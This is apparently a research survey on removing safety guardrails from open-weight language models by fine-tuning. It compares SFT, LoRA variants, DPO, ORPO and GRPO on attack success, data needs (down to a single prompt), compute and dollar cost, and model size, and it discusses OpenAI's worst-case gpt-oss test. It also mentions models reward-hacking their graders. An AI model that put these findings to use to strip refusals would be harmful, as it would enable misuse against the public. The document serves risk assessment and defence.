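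The other three variants modify this idea:

| Variant | Original matrix | What training changes | Trained numbers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Trained | Every entry | 16,777,216 |
| LoRA | Frozen | Two thin matrices | 65,536 |
| QLoRA | Frozen, stored in 4 bits per entry | The same two matrices | 65,536 |
| AdaLoRA | Frozen | Two thin matrices and 8 weights that rank their parts | 65,544, then fewer |
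| IA3 | Frozen | One scaling factor per output | 4,096 |

QLoRA saves memory by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each instead of 16, which reduces those of an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to about 4. AdaLoRA writes the update as $P\Lambda Q$, where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries determine how much each part of the update counts. During training it prunes the parts that contribute least, so that more important matrices keep a higher rank. IA3 adds no matrices. In each layer, it learns factors that scale the keys and values of the attention mechanism and the inner signals of the feed-forward network. Prompt-tuning, which *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) describes alongside LoRA and IA3, freezes the whole model and trains only a few vectors placed in front of the input.

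These are all choices about parameters, and each can be combined with any objective. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that LoRA is common in both SFT and RL. In the six-method comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the DPO and ORPO runs also trained LoRA adapters, so the label "LoRA" is short for SFT with LoRA.

### What a small adapter can do

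After SFT, the average attack success rate across Zhang and colleagues' four models was 59% with LoRA, 55% with QLoRA, 50% with AdaLoRA and 36% with IA3, compared with 29% before training. QLoRA's average was about four points below LoRA's, but it stored the frozen weights in a quarter of the space. AdaLoRA's average was lower than LoRA's mostly because of one model, GLM-4, on which AdaLoRA reached 49% and LoRA 75%.

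IA3 may have performed poorly because it trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, or because it can only rescale signals the model already produces, whereas LoRA can combine them in new ways. Zhang and colleagues tested it only with SFT, so its poor result doesn't show that it would fail with preference optimisation or RL.

Full fine-tuning averaged about 12 points higher than LoRA across the four models, but Gemma 2 accounted for nearly 11 of those points. On the other three models, full fine-tuning averaged two points higher.

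RL seems to lose less than SFT when it has only an adapter to train. Liu and colleagues ran both objectives both ways. Their figures for training all the weights match the averages over their five models, and the LoRA figures presumably cover the same five:

| Trained parameters | Success, SFT | Success, RL | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 8.9 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| All weights | 85.1 | 96.0 | 78.5 | 83.3 |
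| LoRA | 64.3 | 95.1 | 72.5 | 76.1 |

Switching to LoRA lowered attack success by 21 points for SFT but by only one point for RL. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks by six or seven points under both objectives. LoRA saved memory, but it needed several times as many passes over the data, which made training take longer.

The 64.3% for SFT is probably too low. Liu and colleagues tuned the SFT settings with some care for training all the weights, but they describe only one group of settings for LoRA, which they used for both objectives. In the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues, SFT with LoRA usually did about as well as SFT on all the weights.

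When Feng and colleagues switched to LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B, RL removed the guardrail about as thoroughly as it had when training all the weights, but the model's score on WMDP-evil, the test of harmful specialist knowledge, fell from 65.3% to 55.0%. The two SFT runs with LoRA scored 50.9% and 49.3%. RL's lead over the best SFT run on this test shrank from 13 points to four, so the claim that RL is much better at bringing out dangerous knowledge rests partly on results from training every weight.

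With SFT, LoRA weakened both the attack and its side effects, which Feng and colleagues describe as learning less and forgetting less. At the same learning rate, SFT with LoRA scored 36.5% on HarmBench and kept 49.6% accuracy on school mathematics, while SFT on all the weights scored 38.3% and kept 33.2%.

Work on harmless tasks suggests why RL might need so few parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, starting from 76% accuracy. Training 13 parameters raised accuracy to 91% with RL and 83% with SFT, while training 120 raised it to 95% and 84%. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites an explanation from information theory that RL updates need little capacity. A score indicates only how good an answer was, while an SFT example specifies every token, including many unrelated to the skill being taught.

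None of these studies tried to remove guardrails by training only a hundred parameters. But the model is already able to comply with the requests it refuses, so there is little reason to expect that removing refusals takes more trainable parameters than mathematics does. Companies that let customers train only a small adapter shouldn't count that limit as a safeguard.

### Thirteen examples, ten prompts, one prompt

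Zhang and colleagues measured how much data SFT and preference optimisation need by shrinking their training set from 390 examples (30 per harm category) to 13 (one per category). SFT with LoRA needed the least data. Thirteen examples produced a large jump on every model except Gemma 2, and the curves were roughly flat from 65 examples on. ORPO and AdaLoRA rose more gradually, with ORPO ending highest. IA3 and DPO stayed weak at every size. All the curves levelled off before 390 examples, so more data of the same kind would probably have changed little.

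ORPO's slower climb could come from too few updates rather than too few examples, since either would produce the same curve. The smallest runs also had the fewest updates, and ORPO's lower learning rate made each update smaller. Separating the two explanations would require varying the number of examples while holding the number of updates fixed.

RL appears to need even less. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3 on sets of harmful prompts of different sizes, without any answers:

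| Prompts | 10 | 20 | 43 | 64 | 314 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 89.1 | 91.4 | 93.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

Increasing the number of prompts from 10 to 64 added nearly eight points, while increasing it to 314 added just over one more. Even the run with 10 prompts beat SFT on 64 prompts with answers, which reached 84.3%, although here too only fully compliant answers count as successes.

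Microsoft's *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO and repeatedly halved the training set until one prompt remained. Its main measure multiplies the attack success rate by the share of ordinary ability that the model keeps. Across 15 models, this score averaged 81% with the full set of prompts and 79% with one. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the single-prompt run had a higher attack success rate than the full run on four of five safety tests. The exception was StrongREJECT, which also considers how specific and convincing an answer is. On that test, the single prompt scored 46% and the full set 61%. One prompt was therefore enough to stop this model refusing, but its answers may have been less useful.

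### Why the counts are in different units

SFT examples and RL prompts aren't equivalent units of data, so these numbers don't show that RL is 13 times as data-efficient as SFT. An SFT example contains one finished answer, which the model sees again on every pass, while a single RL prompt leads to several new graded answers in every round.

The published settings imply that Liu and colleagues' 64 prompts led to about 25,600 graded answers on Llama-3, or 400 per prompt. Feng and colleagues had 4,000 prompts, over sixty times as many, but their much shorter run implies only about 12,800 graded answers, half as many. Comparing prompt counts alone therefore understates how much data Liu and colleagues' attack used.

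Describing the data as "a single prompt" leaves out just as much. Russinovich and colleagues had the model answer that prompt repeatedly, paid for a commercial language model to grade the answers, and tuned the training settings separately for each model family. The grader supplied most of the information about what counts as a harmful answer, which it had learned from a very large amount of text that the single-prompt figure doesn't include.

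SFT also has a hidden requirement, because someone has to produce the harmful answers used for training. Zhang and colleagues took questions from an existing collection, used jailbreaks to generate several harmful answers to each, chose one by hand and checked the results. An attacker with access to an uncensored model, like the one Liu and colleagues used, can produce thousands of answers cheaply, and one who finds a ready-made dataset doesn't have to produce any.

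A provider that screens uploads needs to know how little suspicious material a customer has to submit, which is one prompt or ten. The number of answers the model writes is more useful for estimating how long an attack takes or what it costs.

### Time and memory

Preference methods should take longer than SFT because their formulas require more calculations. For each training pair, DPO computes the probability of two answers under two models, which makes four calculations. ORPO needs two because it has no reference model, and SFT needs one. Zhang and colleagues measured the same order, with ORPO slightly slower than SFT and DPO much slower than either. QLoRA was a little slower than the other SFT variants, partly because its measured time included compressing the model.

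QLoRA also used the least memory, as expected. More surprisingly, DPO and ORPO generally used less than the other forms of SFT, even though DPO needs a second model as a reference. With an adapter, that second model can take almost no extra memory, because switching the adapter off restores the original model. This explains why DPO needn't use more memory than SFT, but not why it used less. The remaining difference may come from the software, since the SFT and preference runs used different libraries. The result is therefore better evidence about those libraries at their default settings than about the training objectives.

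Feng and colleagues timed SFT and GRPO on the same pair of Nvidia H200 processors, training all the weights:

| Model | SFT, minutes | GRPO, minutes | SFT, GPU-hours | GRPO, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45 | 50 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 55 | 55 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The times are close because the team gave both methods similar computing budgets. GRPO made a fifth as many updates as SFT, since it spends most of its time writing and grading answers. The table therefore shows that GRPO can remove a guardrail in under an hour on two processors, but it doesn't give the minimum for either method. SFT can certainly use less computing time. Feng and colleagues list five earlier studies of harmful fine-tuning that used between 0.38 and 1.08 GPU-hours, mostly on older processors.

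RL can also take longer. Liu and colleagues report that their standard run took about an hour and a half on four H200s, or about six GPU-hours.

These figures weaken a common reason for leaving RL out of a safety test. Zhang and colleagues did not include RLHF because it needs a lot of computing power and human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, and they add that the same obstacles hold back many attackers. This applies to classic RLHF but much less to GRPO with an existing grader, which needs no new human labels.

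### What it costs in money

Renting processors for the runs above is cheap. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, the most expensive run by Feng and colleagues would cost about $9 and the one by Liu and colleagues about $30. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* reports that an RL run with LoRA on a harmless task clearly improved the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters for roughly $9. The 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo by Qi and colleagues cost under $0.20.

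Larger models cost more to fine-tune, though perhaps not prohibitively. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports an April 2026 paper by Yong and colleagues in which about $500 of fine-tuning cut the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, from 100% to 5% on HarmBench. These figures are second-hand, and a fall in refusals is not quite the same as a rise in harmful answers. But if they are roughly right, a private individual could afford to fine-tune one of the largest open models in this way.

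Feng and colleagues also compared their attacks with building a harmful assistant from a raw pre-trained model, which never had guardrails. Published projects that instruction-tuned raw models used 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours and 940,000 to 5 million training examples. This is about 270 to 1,400 times as much computing as the attacks needed, which is why most research assumes that an attacker starts from a finished chat model. At $5 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost $2,500 to $12,800, enough to deter a hobbyist but not a small company. A tamper-resistant chat model therefore offers limited protection if its developer also publishes the raw model.

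### Assuming an attacker of limited means

An attacker's limited money and skill are a poor reason for risk assessors to test only SFT. Such an attacker could reasonably be expected to use SFT with QLoRA, because it needs the least memory and the software is easy to find. This would have worked on three of the four models Zhang and colleagues tested, but not on Gemma 2. ORPO did work on Gemma 2. It needed the same kind of adapter, slightly more time and a set of refusals to go with the harmful answers, so it would cost the attacker only a little more than SFT.

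The skill each method requires is a better basis for distinguishing between them, and GPU-hours don't measure it. An SFT run needs a file of examples and a standard script. A GRPO run also needs a grader whose scores track how harmful the answers are. If the scores don't, the model will learn to exploit the grader. Feng and colleagues saw this reward hacking in their own runs, and an attacker who doesn't read the answers might not notice it.

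Published times also leave out tuning runs and failures, such as the RL setting that ruined Liu and colleagues' Llama-3. With ten failed attempts for every success, the longest run discussed here would cost about $330 instead of about $30. That difference matters little for small models. For a model that costs $500 per attempt, the total would exceed $5,000, and the experience needed to avoid failures would start to become valuable.

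Evaluating the resulting model also takes resources. Feng and colleagues tested only one RL algorithm on their largest model and their reasoning model because evaluating those two was so resource-intensive. A defender who wants to compare several methods needs to run benchmarks, while an attacker can just try the model out, so a thorough safety test may well take more resources than the attack.

Most people who use a model without guardrails will not have removed them themselves. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, anyone can adapt an open-weight model and share it, and nobody can recall it afterwards. LoRA makes sharing convenient because its update can be merged into the original weights, so the modified model is no larger or slower than the original. Once one skilled person has published such a model, everyone else needs only enough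 computing power to run it. Anyone assessing what attackers with limited means can do should therefore also consider what the most capable person willing to share a modified model can do.

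## Does the ranking hold across model families and sizes?

The direct comparisons of training objectives described so far cover a handful of models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Three broader studies each test only one kind of training. Microsoft used GRPO on 15 models, TamperBench used SFT on 21, and a third project used SFT on models with up to 405 billion parameters. Together they show that both SFT and RL can remove guardrails from very different models, but not which works better. The rankings they contain also change from one model family to another.

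### GRPO on 15 models

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft compared GRPO with abliteration and TwinBreak on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters from six families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Ministral, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1. TwinBreak uses pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find parameters involved in refusal, then deletes them.

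The overall score is attack success multiplied by retained ability, based on five safety tests and six tests of ordinary ability. GRPO averaged 81%, its one-prompt version 79%, abliteration 69% and TwinBreak 58%.

The study shows that GRPO works on a wide range of models, but it has no SFT or DPO runs to compare with, so its results can't show that RL ranks above the other training objectives.

The next table gives the scores by family, in per cent. They are averages recalculated from the published test results with equal weight for each test, and they fall within three points of the paper's own averages.

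| Family | Models | ASR before | GRPO | GRPO, one prompt | Abliteration | TwinBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled | 3 | 51 | 81 | 78 | 78 | 60 |
| Gemma | 2 | 11 | 85 | 77 | 75 | 49 |
| gpt-oss | 1 | 3 | 82 | 85 | 78 | not run |
| Llama | 1 | 11 | 84 | 89 | 61 | 68 |
| Ministral | 4 | 22 | 84 | 81 | 38 | not run |
| Qwen | 4 | 14 | 85 | 80 | 89 | 64 |

GRPO's scores differ by only four points between the best and worst model families. Abliteration's scores range from 38% to 89%, and it scores higher than GRPO on Qwen.

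Much of GRPO's lead over abliteration comes from Ministral. On these recalculated scores, GRPO leads by 15 points across all 15 models but by less than four across the 11 that aren't Ministral. On those 11, the one-prompt version is level with abliteration. The team tuned GRPO for each family but downloaded abliterated models that other people had made, and the Ministral ones were in poor condition. One scored 24.5% on MMLU, a knowledge test on which guessing would score 25%, and its accuracy in school mathematics had fallen from 84.8% to 1.7%. Another's file name suggests an older Ministral release, so it may not be an edited version of the model in the comparison. A fairer conclusion is that GRPO was more dependable than other people's attempts at abliteration.

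How harmful the same broken model appears depends heavily on the judge. The judge for Sorry-Bench, a test of unsafe requests in 44 categories, rated none of the model's answers harmful. On three other tests, a different classifier marked 85% to 90% of its answers as unsafe. Most of those are probably false positives, because a model that can no longer do simple arithmetic is unlikely to give useful advice on anything. TwinBreak did similar damage to two models and hardly affected a third, but it scored between 68% and 78% on the other seven.

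Before training, gpt-oss-20b was one of the two models that refused most reliably, but GRPO on a single prompt raised the attack success rate on Sorry-Bench from 13% to 93%. The original model gave no harmful answers in 25 of the 44 categories, while the retrained one gave them at least 60% of the time in every category. This broad effect may be particular to language models. When the team used GRPO to train a safety-tuned image generator on one category of harm, the rate of harmful images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on other categories was weak.

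GRPO sometimes damaged ordinary abilities. It cut accuracy in school mathematics by about a third on both Ministral reasoning models, from 54.6% to 35.5% on the larger and from 35.3% to 23.8% on the smaller. Average utility partly hides such losses. The smaller model's average fell by only about 4% because its MMLU score rose from 45.0% to 59.1%. The case that RL reliably does less damage than SFT rests on a small number of models, and these results weaken it.

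### SFT on 21 models, tuned for each one

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, offers similar breadth for SFT. All its attacks that train weights are forms of SFT, and none use DPO, ORPO or RL. Its main strength is its search for good settings, which runs 40 trials for each pairing of model and fine-tuning attack and keeps the most harmful result within its limit on lost ability. It therefore has much less of a problem with default settings, which made the comparison of six methods by Zhang and colleagues hard to interpret.

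The most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models was jailbreak-tuning, a form of SFT that trains a model to give in to a particular kind of jailbreak. Its lead was small. It averaged 0.84 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.82 for ordinary SFT on all the weights and 0.81 for SFT with LoRA. Fine-tuning on French translations of harmful examples averaged 0.76.

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning made a difference of more than 40 points on Gemma 2 in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but almost none in TamperBench. This may be due to careful tuning or to the choice of models, since TamperBench covers Llama, Mistral and Qwen but not Gemma. It is unclear whether 40 trial runs would be enough for SFT with LoRA to remove Gemma 2's guardrails.

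Family made little difference either. Every undefended model with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached a worst-case score between 0.86 and 0.90. There were smaller differences between base models, which have had only pre-training, and the post-trained versions that companies release for chat. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained versions were usually less harmful after an attack. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, while its base version averaged 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions were usually more harmful, most clearly at 1 billion parameters.

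The two families differ partly in the quality of their harmful answers, which StrongREJECT scores along with refusal. At 8 billion parameters, the attacked Llama models refused equally often with or without post-training, but the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Training a model to follow instructions well also makes it better at following harmful ones once it stops refusing.

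One model, Qwen3-8B, allows a rough comparison between SFT in TamperBench and GRPO in Microsoft's study. Both teams tested it on StrongREJECT and used the benchmark's own fine-tuned evaluator. TamperBench's malicious attacks averaged 0.69, and Microsoft's GRPO run reached 69.9%. The close match may be partly luck, since the first figure averages several attacks while the second comes from a single method, and the teams may have run the model differently. Still, the results don't suggest that RL has a large advantage on this model.

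### Reasoning models and starting safety

Reasoning models often refuse less reliably than ordinary chat models before anyone attacks them. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that they generally do poorly on safety tests, with Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models doing worst. The Ministral models in Russinovich and colleagues' study allow a closer comparison, because Mistral AI released an instruction-tuned and a reasoning version at each of two sizes. These are the average success rates over the five safety tests, in per cent:

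| Model | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, instruction-tuned | 11 | 90 |
| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning | 41 | 90 |
| Ministral 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 12 | 92 |
| Ministral 3 8B, reasoning | 25 | 78 |

The reasoning versions started out more harmful than the others but ended up no more harmful, and the smaller one ended up less harmful. Reasoning models aren't necessarily unsafe at the start, since gpt-oss-20b is one and averaged 3% before training. Liu and colleagues also found that RL brought two reasoning models to about the same success rate as three ordinary ones.

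A model's initial safety hardly predicts how safe it is after GRPO. Across Microsoft's 15 models, the correlation between average attack success rates before and after training is −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Gemma 2 and gpt-oss-20b, the safest at the start, went from about 3% to 86% and 80%, respectively. The two least safe, both distilled DeepSeek models, went from 55% and 59% to 84% and 80%. Similarly, in TamperBench, Mistral-7B-Instruct was much less safe than most models before any attack, with a score of 0.64, but its worst-case score of 0.90 was only just above those of other models its size.

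A low starting rate can still affect which methods work. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2 resisted most forms of SFT, but GRPO removed its guardrails, as ORPO had. GRPO raised Gemma 2's rate to 96% or more on four of the five tests. On the fifth, StrongREJECT, the rate was 42%, the lowest GRPO result for any of the 15 models, so Gemma 2 may have complied without giving especially useful answers.

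A low rate of harmful answers is therefore not evidence that a model will resist retraining. The initial safety training still matters for everyone who uses the model as released. In a blog post about the study, Microsoft says that alignment meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments, and advises teams to repeat their safety tests whenever they fine-tune a model.

### Mixture-of-experts models

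A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Many of the largest open-weight models use this design because it lets a model have many parameters without using them all for each token. If only certain experts handle refusals, training might disable a guardrail just by changing the router so that it sends harmful requests to other experts.

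*Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports that, during fine-tuning, the routing of harmful requests drifted from its original pattern as the model became more harmful. Ordinary data caused some drift, and harmful data caused much more. Drift and harmfulness were highly correlated, but both rise during training, so the correlation doesn't establish that the change in routing caused the loss of safety.

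The results give no sign that a mixture-of-experts design protects a model from guardrail removal or makes it unusually fragile. The only such model in Microsoft's study, gpt-oss-20b, had an overall score after GRPO close to the average for the other 14 models. None of the studies discussed here compares SFT, preference optimisation and RL on a mixture-of-experts model, so it is unknown whether expert routing affects their ranking.

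### Larger models

The best evidence on size comes from *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI. They used SFT on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The training data was 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also used abliteration on every size except the largest, which was too big for their software to handle on eight processors.

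Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biological weapons, and the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge barely changed when the guardrails were removed, but it rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. The team multiplied compliance by accuracy to estimate what it calls effective dangerous capability. If both of those models complied with 95% of requests, their scores would be 0.52 and 0.81. (A compliant model that guessed every answer would get 0.24, so the scale flatters small models.)

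Most of the original models scored below 0.05, regardless of size. A developer who tested only these models would see no increase in risk from the smallest to the largest, although the larger ones had much more knowledge that an attacker could use once the guardrail was removed. Removing the guardrail therefore adds more risk on a larger model, even if it is no easier.

Guardrails may also be somewhat easier to remove from larger models. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster than smaller ones, though Gemma 2 seemed to show the opposite trend. In a few TamperBench runs on larger models, SFT with LoRA raised the harmfulness score to 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.86 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. The runs on the larger models used only 64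 examples, while the main experiments used 1,350.

Small models can look resistant because they aren't very capable. After attack, the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B averaged 0.76 and 0.84, but refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

Model size may also affect how much SFT damages ordinary abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues found that SFT lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses on larger models, while abliteration had almost no effect. On small models, one of RL's main advantages over SFT was that it did less of this damage. That advantage could shrink as models grow, but Dombrowski and colleagues didn't test RL.

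Evidence for models above about 20 billion parameters is very uneven. The studies discussed here apply SFT to several Llama and Qwen models of this size, RL only to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and DPO and ORPO to none. No study compares two training objectives for removing refusals at this size, so applying the rankings from small models to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is extrapolation.

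### OpenAI's worst-case test before release

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to misbehave because it wanted to know how much harm other people could do with the model. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who was technically skilled, could run RL and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They chose RL because they wanted to estimate the most such an attacker could achieve, and OpenAI's internal RL methods were its most effective way of improving a model. They treated it as already established that SFT can remove refusals.

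After RL had almost completely removed the refusals, the team trained one version to do as well as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another at cybersecurity exercises. They compared both versions with other open-weight models and with o3, then a leading closed model from OpenAI. OpenAI had placed o3 below the "High" level in its risk framework. For biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

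Training made a large difference in biology. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On external tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

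In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. The original model had never refused those tasks, so removing refusals exposed no hidden ability. Every model scored 0% on the simulated networks unless it received hints.

OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to the risk from existing models, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because the team did not give rival open-weight models the same training and so probably underestimated them. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if each new model is compared only with existing ones, a series of slightly more capable releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

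*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) interprets the same test less reassuringly. It cites gpt-oss-120b's score on the practical biology test, 1.2 points behind OpenAI's best closed model, as a sign of how far the gap between open and closed models had narrowed. Both readings fit the results. The model was no more dangerous than o3 overall, but OpenAI gave up control of it while keeping control of o3.

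Few other developers seem to have done anything similar. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the public reports on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found no sign that their developers had measured dangerous capabilities with the guardrails removed. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did something partly similar when they tested a Chinese model's cyber capabilities shortly before its weights were due to be released. They published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

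A developer who runs such a test also has to decide what result would rule out a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. It argues that these models need a different margin of safety from closed ones because few safeguards remain after release. OpenAI used the same "High" level for gpt-oss as for its closed models, but gave more weight than in earlier releases to how gpt-oss compared with models already available.

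## Why do the methods leave different marks on a model?

Two retrained models can answer the same share of harmful requests and still differ in how they write, what else they can do and how they process a request internally. Researchers explain these differences in three main ways. First, RL trains on the model's own answers, so it needs to change the model less than SFT does. Second, safety training mostly affects how an answer begins, so a small change in how the model starts its answers may be enough to undo it. Third, making a refusal less likely doesn't specify what the model should write instead. All three explanations have supporting evidence, but much of it comes from harmless tasks, single models or a handful of prompts.

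### Complying in the model's own words

Suppose a model starts out refusing most harmful requests and ends up always complying. Call the starting model $\pi_0$, the final one $q$ and the set of all compliant answers $A$. The KL divergence between the two models then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=-\log\pi_0(A)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid A)\big)$$

The first part comes from no longer refusing. It depends only on how often the starting model complied, so it is the same for every training method. In the toy model, which complied once in a hundred tries, it is 4.61. The second part measures how much the new model's answers differ from those the starting model gave on the rare occasions when it complied. It is zero if training only makes those answers more common, and it grows as their content and wording change.

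RL tends to keep the second part small because it can only reward answers the model has just written. SFT trains the model to imitate text by another writer, with different vocabulary, layout and habits. If that text diverges from the model's own by an average of 0.2 per token, a 200-token answer adds 40 to the total, nearly nine times as much as giving up the refusal adds.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove a general version of this in *RL's Razor*. They show that policy-gradient training (the family that includes PPO and GRPO) converges to the model closest to the starting model among all those that always earn the reward. The proof assumes a yes-or-no reward and a set of possible models that is closed under blending, which real networks don't satisfy, so it describes a tendency rather than a guarantee. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the related result that RL strengthens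 every successful strategy the model already has, while SFT strengthens only the ones in its examples.

Liu and colleagues measured how far harmful SFT and harmful RL had moved a model from the original. They also measured entropy, which is higher when a model's answers are more varied:

| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, harmful prompts | 0 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
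| KL, ordinary prompts | 0 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Entropy, harmful prompts | 2.63 | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| Entropy, ordinary prompts | 1.98 | 2.36 | 2.51 |

By KL divergence, RL moved the model about a sixth as far as SFT on both kinds of prompt. The figures must be averages per token and not totals for whole answers. RL raised Llama-3's success rate from 1.8% to 96.9%, and a change that large takes a divergence of at least 3.8 over whole answers, however training achieves it. (Liu and colleagues don't name the model next to these figures, but the minimum is above 1 for all five that they trained.)

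Over a 125-token answer, the 3.8 for switching from refusing to complying comes to 0.03 per token, which is almost all of RL's figure. Harmful answers are often longer, though. At 400 tokens, the totals would be 12 for RL and 72 for SFT, and the switch would account for less than 4 of each. Most of the gap between the methods would then come from the content and style of the compliant answers. This is consistent with an uncensored Gemma model having written the SFT examples.

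Both methods raised entropy, meaning that the model's answers became more varied, but RL raised it more than SFT did. A rise is expected on harmful prompts, where less formulaic answers replace refusals. But entropy also rose on ordinary prompts, where there were few refusals to replace. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra variety may even help with ordinary tasks. Since RL changed the model less than SFT by one measure and more by the other, it is too strong to say that RL barely changes the model.

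RL also had the larger effect in their third measurement. They shifted the model's weights in two directions and mapped where it still behaved safely. The original model had a large safe region. SFT shrank that region, and RL nearly eliminated it. A map of two directions covers very little of a space with billions of dimensions, but it suggests that a small change in outputs can accompany a thorough loss of the guardrail.

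### Does a smaller shift preserve other abilities?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on harmless tasks. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, using SFT or RL (GRPO) with a wide range of settings. RL improved the new skill while scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. SFT reached similar levels only by lowering those scores. With either method, how much a model forgot depended mainly on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. This divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

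It accounted for 96% in a smaller experiment, where a network learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many labellings were correct. RL left the network free to settle on any of them, while SFT imposed an arbitrary one. When the researchers instead used SFT to teach the correct labelling closest to the network's original outputs, the network forgot less than it had under RL. In this experiment at least, forgetting depended on how far the target was from those original outputs, not on the training objective.

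Unlike SFT, RL uses the model's own answers and also learns from bad ones. To separate these two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a form of RL that ignores wrong answers, and it behaved like GRPO. They also ran SimPO, a preference method, on pairs from outside sources, and it behaved like SFT. So the source of the answers seems to explain RL's advantage. If this carries over to guardrail removal, DPO and ORPO with supplied pairs should damage ordinary abilities about as much as SFT does.

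In the six-method comparison by Zhang and colleagues, DPO and ORPO did less damage than SFT with LoRA, but they also used a much lower learning rate. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) suggests that this matters a great deal. Joshi and colleagues reran several of the experiments behind the claim that SFT forgets more. In one, they compared two SFT runs that taught Qwen2.5-7B to use tools. The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on the old skills. In another, a gentler SFT run matched GRPO's gain on Llama-3.1-8B with essentially no forgetting.

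Joshi and colleagues conclude that on-policy training isn't what makes learning without forgetting possible. They also tested an on-policy method in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the right answer. This method worked across a wider range of settings than SFT, but the model could still forget badly when they chose settings only to improve the new skill.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO, an RL method, on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. GRPO consistently caused less forgetting. Removing its KL penalty made little difference in most tests, so the penalty wasn't the main reason.

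One of their results is hard to explain with the theory. In one variant of SFT, each model trained on its own correct answers, written before training began. A lemma in *RL's Razor* shows that keeping a model's successful answers and discarding the rest gives the distribution closest to the model's own that always succeeds. This variant should therefore have forgotten very little, but it forgot much more than RL. Forgetting fell substantially when the team had the model write new answers before each pass over the data.

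The two may be compatible because the lemma covers everything a model could write, whereas a training run repeatedly uses a limited sample, so the model can drift towards those particular texts. A high learning rate would make this worse, which would also fit the findings of Joshi and colleagues.

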